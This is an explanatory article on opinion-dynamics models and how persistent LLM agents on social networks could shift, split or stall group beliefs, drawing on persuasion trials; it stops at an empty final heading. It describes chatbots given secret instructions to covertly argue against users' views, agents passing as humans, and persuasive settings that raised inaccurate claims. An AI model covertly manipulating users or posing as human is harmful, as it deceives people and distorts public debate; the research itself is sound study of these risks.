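# How AI agents in social networks could shift collective beliefs

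## Opinions, networks and AI participants

Opinion dynamics is the study of how the opinions in a group change as its members see and respond to one another's. Sociologists and statisticians developed its first models between the 1950s and the 1970s, and physicists, economists and computer scientists later joined them. The classical models assume human participants, but He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that this assumption no longer holds online. A program built on a large language model (an AI system that produces text) can now join a discussion, post and answer objections. An AI agent is a program that takes part in a group in this way, rather than helping one person in private. The important question is whether a few such agents can move a group to a view it would not otherwise have reached, split it into camps, or keep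 it from settling at all.

### Belief, expression and convention

A collective belief is a distribution of individual opinions, meaning how many people hold each possible view. The possible views depend on the scale. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the common scales, which include yes or no, a five-point survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and any number between 0 and 1. The European Social Survey, for example, asks people to place themselves between 0 (European unification has already gone too far) and 10 (it should go further). The collective belief is then the share of people at each of the eleven points. The average can mislead, because if half the population answers 0 and half answers 10, the average is 5 even though nobody gave that answer.

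People's private beliefs can differ from what they express. They sometimes keep quiet or go along with others, and even an honest expression can be less precise than the belief behind it. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) gives the example of an election, where support for a candidate comes in degrees but each voter casts a single vote. Someone whose support drops from 90% to 55% still votes the same way, so a study that counts votes misses the change.

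A shared convention is a practice that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left or using a particular word for a thing. Unlike a belief, it does not require anyone to think something is true. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a small minority that can get a group to adopt a new name for an object may not be able to change what people think about immigration. Starnini and colleagues list the dynamics of language and of culture among the fields related to opinion dynamics, but leave both out of their review.

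### The network as a table, and the DeGroot rule

A social network can be modeled as a table of who listens to whom. Each person's row shows the share of their attention that they give to each person in the network, including themselves, so the row adds up to 1. The table need not be symmetric. For example, a celebrity may not read posts by the people who follow them.

The best-known update rule, meaning the rule by which a participant turns the opinions it sees into its next opinion, takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person's next opinion is the weighted average of the opinions that person sees, with the numbers in the row as weights. If T is the table and p(t) the list of everyone's opinions in round t, then p(t) = T p(t−1). Take three people with this table:

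| | attention to Ana | attention to Ben | attention to Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Cleo** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo are discussing a proposal and score their support from 0 to 100. Ana starts at 0, Ben at 50 and Cleo at 100. In the first round, Ana moves to ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25, Ben stays at 50 and Cleo moves to 87.5. In the second, Ben moves to ¼ × 25 + ½ × 50 + ¼ × 87.5, or about 53.1.

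| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 53.1 | 78.1 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 71.9 | 26.6 |

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why the gap between the highest and lowest opinions keeps shrinking. Someone at the bottom of the range must be listening to somebody higher up, and someone at the top to somebody lower down, so both extremes move inward. This requires that attention flows from everyone to everyone, directly or through others, and that opinions do not cycle. If Ana and Ben were alone and each listened only to the other, they would swap opinions every round forever.

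Ana, Ben and Cleo end up in agreement at 60, although their starting opinions averaged 50. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, with weights that come from the table. A person's share in the outcome is the sum of their listeners' shares (including their own, since they also listen to themselves), each multiplied by the attention that listener pays them. The shares are 0.2 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo, so the final opinion is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 60. Ana and Cleo have the same place in the network, since each hears only Ben and gets a quarter of his attention. Cleo's share is twice Ana's because she closes 1/4 of the gap between her opinion and Ben's each round, while Ana closes 1/2. The fraction of the gap that one exposure closes is called the influence weight, here Ben's on each of them.

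Golub and Jackson call the rule a useful first approximation but acknowledge its defects. People who follow it never change whom they trust, and they count the same information more than once. For example, Ben's opinion after the first round already contains a quarter of Ana's starting view, but in the second round Ana treats it as new information.

Other rules make different assumptions. In the voter model, a person picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's opinion. Under a majority rule, people adopt the view most of their neighbours hold. In bounded-confidence models, people average as in DeGroot's rule but ignore opinions too far from their own. A Bayesian participant treats each expressed opinion as evidence, works out what the speaker must have known to say it, and revises by the laws of probability, discounting anything heard twice. A well-known variant of DeGroot's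 rule adds anchoring, a permanent pull towards the opinion a person started with.

### Which rule people follow

Economists have tested these rules in the laboratory, mostly by comparing the DeGroot rule with the Bayesian one. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Participants saw two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. The experimenters picked a bag at random and gave each of seven players a private signal about which bag it was, correct with probability 5/7. The players guessed, saw the guesses of their neighbours in the network, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They earned money for a correct guess.

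Players in this experiment could pass on only a colour, not how confident they were, so "DeGroot" here means following the local majority. Under this rule, a small circle can get stuck on a wrong guess if each member has more links inside the circle than outside. Once all the members make the same guess, each sees a majority for it every round and never changes it. In cases where a circle had agreed on the wrong colour and Bayesian players would have corrected the mistake, the Indian circles stayed stuck 94.6% of the time and the Mexican ones 30.3%. When a Bayesian could have learned nothing new from a neighbour, players still reacted to that neighbour 93.1% of the time in India and 61.4% in Mexico. From the whole course of play, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the Indian villagers and 50% of the Mexican students were Bayesian.

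*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later corrected one of the original paper's theorems, about when a Bayesian should imitate a neighbour, and confirmed that the experimental results and estimates stand. The figure for the students is imprecise, however, with a standard error of 0.184 and a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 86%. The two samples also differ in schooling, country and year, so the experiment cannot show why the students did better.

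Other experiments favour the DeGroot rule on balance, but they don't show that people follow it. In networks of three, where the Bayesian calculation is manageable, players came close to it. Corazzini and colleagues let groups of four pass on exact numbers, which is nearer to DeGroot's original rule, and the final averages showed the double counting that the rule predicts. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, describe their results as part of a growing body of evidence that people fail to allow for sources that share an origin. Grimm and Mengel (2018), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, found more mixed results. The DeGroot rule matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian one, but each predicted only about 25% to 30% of the beliefs on which groups agreed. Their participants discounted neighbours whose information overlapped,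 but more crudely than a Bayesian would.

Researchers have only recently begun to study larger groups in the laboratory. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared networks of 40 people. A wrong consensus was more likely to last where a few celebrities had everyone's attention, and disagreement was more likely to last where people clustered with others like themselves. Both patterns fit DeGroot updating.

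The most detailed test so far fits the DeGroot rule less well. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) had groups of 18 play 410 games on seven different networks, with private signals that were right 70% of the time. The DeGroot rule predicts that players in tight clusters will adopt the local majority's guess in the second round and keep it. Players who already agreed with the majority followed this prediction 96.0% of the time, but those who would have had to change their guess followed it only 50.1% of the time. Both theories also predict that in the network where everyone could see everyone, the whole group would be right from the second round on, but people fell well short of this. Giving extra weight to a player's own signal did not make the DeGroot rule fit the results. People were more likely to change their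 guess when the evidence against them was more lopsided, and they were slow to imitate a better-informed neighbour.

The experimenters stress that these are guesses rather than beliefs. A player who stays with white after seeing a blue majority may have become much less sure of it. Still, players earned more for being right, so anyone who had come to think blue more likely had good reason to switch. Simple averaging therefore seems to exaggerate how quickly people yield to those around them, and models built on it may overstate how easily a few agents can win over a group. It is less clear how far the laboratory results apply to politics, because every game had a right answer and the players had no stake in any particular colour.

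### Steering, polarization and stall

Steering is a shift in the group's opinions towards the position an agent promotes, compared with where they would have ended up without that agent. The comparison is needed because a group's opinions can also move without the agent. If Cleo had listened to Ben as much as Ana does, the three would have agreed on 50 instead of 60, so her reluctance steered the group by 10 points. In a simulation, He and colleagues measure steering this way with 200 stand-ins for human users and 80 AI agents that argue against the majority view. On capitalism, opponents made up 2.0% of the stand-ins at the end of the run without agents and 35.2% with them, a shift of 33.2 percentage points. On feminism, the same number of agents raised opposition by half a percentage point. The stand-ins were themselves language models, conditioned on the profiles of real Reddit users,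 so the figures illustrate the measure but are weak evidence of how far people would move.

Polarization means that opinions have gathered in camps that are far apart. Noorazar uses the word only for exactly two clusters and calls three or more fragmentation. A common single-number measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example above, it falls from 1,667 to about 120 over the three rounds. Variance is easy to compute and compare, but it measures how spread out opinions are, not whether they form camps. A group split evenly between 25 and 75 has a variance of 625, while one spread evenly from 0 to 100 has no camps but a higher variance of 833. It helps to look at the full distribution before calling a group polarized.

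A stall is a state in which a group that could agree keeps fluctuating or stays undecided. A polarized group may be settled, with two camps that never change their views, so measuring a stall means tracking change over time. The games of Agranov and colleagues offer a practical test. A game ended once all 18 players had kept their guesses for three rounds in a row, whether or not they agreed. If that had not happened by round 50, the computer began to end the game at random. Of the 410 games, 31 reached this point, and 22 of those were among the first two games of a session, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the task explains much of the fluctuation. The count depends on the cutoff, because at round 50 a slow group looks the same as one that will never settle.

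### How a language-model agent differs from a scripted bot

Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot publishes stored messages or reacts to keywords. It can repeat and amplify a view but can't defend it, as anyone who argues with it soon notices. Agents built on language models have four properties, according to He and colleagues: their writing is hard to tell from a person's, they can sustain an argument over a long exchange, they adapt their replies to the conversation, and their operator can set their number, timing, position and style of persuasion.

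The evidence for the first property comes from earlier studies that He and colleagues cite, in which people identified AI-written text with 50% to 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Their own simulation had no human readers, so it adds no evidence on this point. The second property is something agents can do but don't have to. The agents in the simulation held fixed positions because the researchers configured them that way, but an operator could instead tell an agent to concede good points or look for common ground.

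In the DeGroot table, an AI agent has one row and one column, like any other participant. The operator can set the row, which lists how much weight the agent gives each participant's opinion. The column lists how much weight each participant gives the agent's opinion, so it depends on the other participants and on the platform that decides what they see.

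## Persistence: can one agent that never changes its mind capture a group?

An operator can set an AI agent's row of the DeGroot table to 1 for the agent itself and 0 for everyone else. The agent then gives no weight to anyone else's opinion, so its own never changes. A participant whose expressed opinion never, or hardly ever, changes is a persistent agent, also known in the literature as a stubborn agent, zealot, inflexible or committed agent.

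Suppose Cleo becomes an agent that never changes its mind. Ana and Ben keep their rows from the earlier example, but Cleo stops listening to Ben and stays at 100.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 96.4 | 97.5 | 100 |

When Cleo still listened a little, the three agreed on 60. Now that she has stopped listening, Ana and Ben are moving toward 100, although Ben pays Cleo no more attention than before and Ana never hears her.

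### The capture argument

The same thing happens in a group of any size if five premises hold:

1. People average the opinions they see, as in the DeGroot rule.
2. They keep no anchor, so their starting views have no lasting pull on them. This also rules out a second persistent agent with a different view.
3. The agent reaches everyone, either directly or through a chain of people who listen to one another.
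4. The agent never moves.
5. The discussion lasts long enough.

It follows that every opinion converges to the agent's. Call the distance between a person's opinion and the agent's that person's gap. Someone who averages can't end a round with a gap larger than the weighted average gap of those they listened to. The agent's gap is zero, so if everyone gives the agent a weight of at least w > 0, nobody's new gap can be more than (1−w) times the largest old one. After t rounds, the largest gap is at most (1−w)^t times its starting size, so it shrinks towards zero.

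Some people may hear the agent only through others, as Ana does. Let k be the number of links between the agent and the person farthest from it, and let m be the smallest nonzero weight in the table. After k rounds, at least m^k of each person's opinion comes from the agent, so the largest gap is multiplied by at most 1−m^k every k rounds and also shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't use the number of people.

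*Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) states the result as a lemma about the fragility of the DeGroot rule and describes it as already known. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (2021), has a short proof that traces opinions back to their sources. It uses a random walk that starts at Ana and moves at each step to someone the current person listens to, chosen with a probability equal to the attention that person gives them. Ana's opinion in round t is the average of people's starting opinions, each weighted by the probability that the walk is at that person after t steps. Because the agent listens only to itself, the walk can't leave once it reaches the agent. In a finite connected network the walk eventually gets there, so in the end Ana's opinion comes entirely from the agent.

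On an infinite network, the walk may never return. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2012) cites a matching result that in the voter model, where people copy a random neighbour, a single zealot wins over a whole grid in one or two dimensions, but not in more.

An agent can capture a group even if its opinion sometimes moves. *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion* (Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo, 2019) simulates a network of 100 people who all agree, then gives one of them a lasting bias towards a new value. That person still listens to their neighbours, but the bias keeps pulling them back. The whole group ends at the new value because nobody else has a bias towards the old one. An AI agent could therefore concede points and soften its position during a conversation and still capture such a group, as long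 as it always returned to the view its operator chose.

Amir and colleagues also prove that one participant without a fixed view can move the consensus anywhere by slightly misreading the others. In the original table, the three agree on 60. If Ben hears everyone else as one point more favourable than they are, he adds half a point each round, because half his attention goes to others. His share in the outcome is 0.4, so the consensus rises by 0.2 points a round and reaches 100 after about 200 rounds. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of language-model agents that started at an average of 0.50 and were set to believe whatever they heard. Groups built on GPT-5.4, whose misreadings mostly cancelled out, agreed on 0.50. Those built on Llama 4 Scout misread messages in one direction and agreed on 0.01.

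### How long capture takes

If everyone gives the agent weight w directly, the gap is multiplied by 1−w each round. It halves in ln 2 / −ln(1−w) rounds, or roughly 0.69/w.

| Influence weight w | Rounds to close half the gap | Rounds to close 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,301 |

A round here is one exposure, so if people see the agent once a day, a weight of 0.01 moves them halfway in about ten weeks, and a weight of 0.001 takes almost two years. Few online discussions last that long, but disputes over immigration or vaccines can.

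These figures assume that the agent speaks to everyone. If it reaches only a few people, the size of the group does matter. Suppose 1,000 people have equal shares in the outcome, and only one of them listens to the agent, with a weight of 0.01. The average opinion moves by about a hundred-thousandth of the gap each round, so halving the gap takes at least about 69,000 rounds. Amir and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 by 100 participants, each averaging the views of up to eight neighbours, with one stubborn agent among them. The agent's eight neighbours each give it an eighth of their attention, which adds up to the full attention of one person in 10,000. By the same calculation, halving the average gap takes at least 6,900 rounds. In practice it takes longer, because the agent's neighbours move towards its view early, and after that it shifts them less each round. The theorem that one agent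 with few listeners can capture a large group is therefore correct but has little practical importance.

### People who keep an anchor

The premise that matters most is that people keep no anchor. In the 1990s the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the DeGroot rule so that a person's starting opinion stays in force. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person's next opinion is

x(t+1) = (1−a) × (weighted average of the opinions they see) + a × (their starting opinion).

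The number a is the anchor weight. At a = 0 the model is the DeGroot rule, and at a = 1 the person's opinion never changes. Many papers use the susceptibility λ = 1−a instead.

To see what an anchor does to a persistent agent, put everyone's starting opinion at 0 and the agent's at 1. Everyone gives the agent weight w and the rest of the group 1−w. If the group has settled at x, then another round must leave it there:

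x = (1−a) × [w + (1−w)x], which gives x = (1−a)w / (a + (1−a)w).

This is the share of the gap that the agent finally closes.

| Anchor weight a | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |

The agent closes about half the gap between the group's position and its own when the anchor weight equals its influence weight, and much less when the anchor is several times stronger. More time no longer lets it close the rest. With a = 0.05 and w = 0.01, the group makes half of its eventual move in about 11 rounds, then slows to a stop with 84% of the gap remaining.

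This works even if only some people have an anchor, because they keep pulling the others back toward the original view. If people pay equal attention to everyone else in the group, the average shift depends only on the average anchor. Suppose nine people in ten have no anchor and the tenth has an anchor weight of 0.5, so that the average is 0.05. With w = 0.01, the nine end up 17% of the way to the agent, instead of all the way as they would without the tenth.

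### How strongly people anchor

The evidence that people anchor to their initial opinions is stronger than the evidence on how much they do. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's judgement that no other model of opinion change has been tested in a sustained series of human experiments. Friedkin co-invented the model, so this judgement isn't neutral, but the experiments do favour some anchoring over none.

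It is harder to take a number from them. Friedkin and Johnsen usually assume that a person's anchor weight equals the weight they give their own current opinion. The tutorial drops this assumption, and the difference is crucial to the capture argument. Someone with no anchor who gives 95% weight to their own current opinion moves slowly but is never pulled back, so they end at the agent's view. Someone with an anchor weight of 5% may move quickly at first but stops short of that view. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) also points out that researchers interchangeably use two versions of the model that aren't mathematically equivalent, only one of which includes a person's current opinion in the average.

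In a short experiment, people who change their minds slowly look much like people who are anchored to their original opinions. The players in the games of Agranov and colleagues were often reluctant to change their guesses. That reluctance would slow an agent down, but it doesn't show that the players had a permanent anchor that would stop it. A better test would be to remove the agent partway through and see whether people drift back toward their original opinions, as they would if they were anchored, or stay where they are. With an anchor weight of 0.05, they would undo half the shift in about 14 rounds.

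Whether an anchor lasts for months depends on what it is. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) treats it as the lasting effect of outside factors that influenced the group in the past. If those factors fade, the anchor might too. *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview* (2025) describes a version of the model in which the fixed opinion is private and only the expressed one moves. In that case, an agent could change what people say in public without changing what they believe. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 and other models, stubborn agents kept their views only if they gradually forgot old messages. Without forgetting, the messages accumulated until they outweighed the agents' starting views, and the group nearly agreed. The same could happen to a person who treats their starting view as a fixed amount of evidence.

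Still, the capture argument requires an average anchor close to zero, so it fails if even a few people are firmly anchored. Most groups that argue about politics or religion contain such people, so an agent with an influence weight of 0.01 is more likely to cause a limited shift than to capture the group.

### Groups that don't average

Capture also depends on people changing their opinions in small steps. Under a majority rule, someone with six neighbours who say no and one agent that says yes will keep saying no, however long the agent persists. Under the DeGroot rule, the same disagreement shifts that person's opinion slightly each round, and the shifts add up. Amir and colleagues show that rounding opinions to a coarse scale is enough to limit how far the agent's influence spreads, so rounding belongs among the safeguards.

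*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves that opinions under the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen averaging rules cannot leave the range of the starting opinions. In a real discussion, however, two people who mildly favour a plan can each hear a new argument for it and both end up strongly in favour.

Language models don't seem to average opinions either. In the all-AI groups of *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the final average opinion by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mostly stopped the groups from agreeing. Groups built on a Llama model reached consensus in every run without stubborn agents and in none with them, and the consensus rate for a Gemma 2 model fell from 90.7% to 25.9%. These results show that the capture theorem is a poor guide to groups made up mostly of AI agents, but the study had no human participants,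 so it can't show how people would respond.

### Fresh information and people who stop listening

In the DeGroot rule people receive information once, at the start. Real people keep reading the news. Suppose that in every round each person also gives weight f to an outside source that reports the truth. The source then acts like a second persistent participant, and the group settles at a point w/(w+f) of the way from the truth to the agent. If people trust the news as much as the agent, they stop halfway. (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, show that persistent agents with different views can also keep the others from ever settling.)

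Vial and Subramanian (2022), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, reach the bleaker result that bots can persuade everyone despite an endless supply of true news. In their model each person keeps two tallies, such as the number of news items that favour each of two parties. Every round they add a new item, which reflects the true state of affairs, and then average their tallies with those of the accounts they follow. Bots always report zero items for one party and a growing number for the other. If everyone is connected to a bot, even indirectly, everyone ends up believing the bots.

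Bots take time to capture a group, and until then people believe the truth for a while. Vial and Subramanian prove, for large random networks, that the turning point depends on the share of bots among the accounts a typical person follows. If the share is 1 in 1,000, people learn the truth in far fewer than 1,000 rounds and "forget" it after many more than 1,000. Researchers would therefore conclude that the bots had failed if they stopped a study early, and would miss the long period in which people were right if they computed only the final state. The early period may matter most in an election campaign, because the campaign ends on a fixed date.

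People can also stop listening. Golub and Jackson keep the weights fixed, but they suggest at the end of their paper that a society might learn well if most of its members came to ignore stubborn groups. If the agent's weight w changes from round to round, the fraction of the gap that remains is the product of (1−w) over all rounds. Suppose the weight starts at 0.01 and falls by 5% each round as people lose patience. The weights then add up to only 0.2 over all future rounds, and the agent ever closes only about 18% of the gap. If the weight falls by 1% a round instead, the weights add up to 1 and the agent closes 63%.

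An agent is therefore more likely to keep its audience if it doesn't look stubborn. Unlike a scripted bot, a language-model agent can vary its arguments and yield on details. In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, yielding for a while doesn't prevent an agent from getting the final outcome it was aiming for.

### When averaging crowds find the truth

The results so far hold whether or not the agent is right. Now suppose that each person in a group starts with the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average, and that the group follows the DeGroot rule. Golub and Jackson prove that, as the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest weight that any one person's starting belief has in the consensus shrinks to zero.

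Errors cancel only when no one person has a large share of the influence on the consensus. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity and are typically off by 10. If they all have equal influence, the consensus is typically off by 1, and with 10,000 people by 0.1. If one person has half the influence and the others split the rest equally, the consensus is typically off by about 5, however many more people join.

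A persistent agent has all the influence on the group's final belief. Everyone else's information has no effect, so the group ends up exactly as wrong as the agent, even if it includes ten thousand well-informed people. Golub and Jackson deliberately leave this case out because they want to know how a network combines many noisy signals, none of them "accurate or persistent".

An agent can have outsized influence without being fully persistent. In one of the paper's examples, a leader gives weight δ to the followers, and each follower gives weight w to the leader and the rest to themselves. The leader's share of influence is w/(w+δ), however many followers there are. If w = 0.01, that share is 50% when the leader listens as much as the followers do (δ = 0.01) and 91% when the leader listens a tenth as much, and the crowd fails to find the truth in both cases.

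Persistence can also help a group, because by the same proof an agent that holds to a true view brings everyone to the truth. Golub and Jackson describe another benefit, from earlier work by Bala and Goyal in which people watch one another's choices and how they turn out, rather than exchanging opinions. Someone who keeps trying an unpopular method lets the neighbours see how well it works, and if it is better, they adopt it. Persistence does the most damage on questions where nobody can check the answer against results.

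### Persistence, persuasiveness and confidence

Persistence is an agent's resistance to changing its own mind, while persuasiveness is its ability to change other people's. In the DeGroot table, persistence is a property of the agent's row and persuasiveness of its column. The leader example separates the two, because the distance between leader and followers shrinks by the factor 1−w−δ each round.

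| | Attention from followers, w | Attention to followers, δ | Group's move after 30 rounds | Group's final move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive and open-minded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| Unpersuasive and persistent | 0.001 | 0 | 3% | 100% |

The persuasive leader does far better in any discussion of ordinary length. The persistent leader overtakes it only after about 690 rounds, and only if nobody has an anchor. With an average anchor weight of 0.05, the persistent leader would never get past 2%. Persistence determines where a group without anchors ends up, but the influence weight matters more in a short discussion or a group with anchors.

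A fixed table of weights also assumes that an agent's stubbornness doesn't affect its weight, which may be wrong. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) derives the same formula for the leader's share in networks of language-model agents, but acknowledges that fixed weights leave out the effects of verbosity, rhetorical dominance and persuasive argument. Other agents might give more weight to an agent that never changes its mind because it seems principled, or less because it seems closed-minded.

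Confidence is a third property, and neither of the other two implies it. An agent can say it is only 60% sure and repeat that forever, or sound certain and change its mind the next day. The DeGroot rule doesn't represent confidence, since each opinion is a single number. In Vial and Subramanian's model, confidence is the size of a participant's tallies. Tallies of 700 items out of 1,000 and 7 out of 10 give the same estimate, but the larger tally counts for more when people average. The bots never change their minds, and they also become more confident because their tally grows every round. This growth lets the bots outweigh the true news. Suppose everyone gives half their weight to the accounts they follow, 1% of which are bots. If the bots' tally stayed at a single item, the same equations would put people's final estimate only about 1% below the truth.

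## Influence weight: how far an AI agent moves one person

An agent's influence weight is the shift that one exposure causes, divided by the gap between the person's position and the agent's before the exposure. If someone at 20 on a 100-point scale talks to an agent that argues for 80 and ends up at 23, the shift is 3 points and the gap was 60, so the weight is 3/60 = 0.05.

Experimenters can measure the shift against a control group, but the gap between the person's initial opinion and the agent's position is harder to measure. Researchers usually tell a model to argue for a statement and don't record how strongly worded a version it defends. The calculations below assume the agent's position is at the end of the scale. If it argued for something milder, the gap was smaller and the true weight is larger.

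An influence weight measured in a single experimental conversation also may not predict the effect of repeated conversations online. If each conversation closed 20% of the remaining gap between the person's view and the agent's (a weight of 0.2), ten conversations would close 89% of the original gap. But the shift may fade between conversations, and the tenth may add little if the agent used its best arguments in the first. People in an experiment also listen because they are paid to, whereas people online choose whom to listen to.

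### Trials with paid participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points compared with the control group, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. The larger shift among opponents fits the DeGroot rule, in which people move in proportion to the gap between their view and the other party's. If the model's position is 100, the typical participant started at 50 and the typical opponent at 25, the influence weights are 9.4/50 = 0.19 and 15.2/75 = 0.20.

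An agent's weight depends on its audience, but in these results the operator could raise it too. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of several draft replies, so someone running many agents wouldn't need an expensive model. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opponents 26.5 points, a weight of about 0.35 on the same assumption. With those settings, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

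People move much less on presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. If those voters started 50 to 100 points away from full support for the candidate the model argued for, the influence weights are 0.04 to 0.08 for the Harris model and 0.02 to 0.03 for the Trump model.

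Waldron gives a shift of about 10 points for Canada and Poland. According to the study's supplement, this is the difference between people who talked to a model supporting one candidate and people who talked to a model supporting the other, so each model accounts for only part of it. In Poland, the model supporting Karol Nawrocki moved participants 5.2 points. They started at about 43 on a scale where 100 means full preference for Nawrocki, so they moved 5.2 of the remaining 57 or so points, a weight of about 0.09. The difference between the two Polish groups fell from 9.9 points to 2.2 when the models were instructed to avoid facts.

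Chatbots shifted support for two policies more than campaign advertisements did in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement, an estimate that Chen and colleagues adapted from an earlier experiment. These percentages can't be converted into influence weights, because they measure changes in the share of people who support a policy, not how far each person's opinion moved. A small shift in opinion can change that share a lot if many people start close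 to the threshold between supporting the policy and not supporting it.

Chen and colleagues also found that the advice to use facts helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

### AI agents against skilled people

An AI agent in a discussion competes with human participants, who have their own influence weights. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and humans persuade people in text chats on British policy questions. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

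| Persuader | Shift compared with control, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. This coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

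The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did just as well as the debaters. An agent that passes for a person on a social network can't reply to every comment almost instantly with 300 words, so it should have about the weight of a very good human debater, which is still roughly twice the weight of an ordinary member of the public.

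Influence weight measures changes in opinion, but agents can also change what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing required a name and an email address. The models and prompts that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An agent with a low influence weight could therefore still make a cause look more popular by getting existing supporters to act.

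### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these trials guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for at least four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

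In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The second group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone was paid for holding at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

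Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), or 0.05 points on the five-point answer scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the effect is barely distinguishable from none. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. If the question had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

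### Where the tenfold difference comes from

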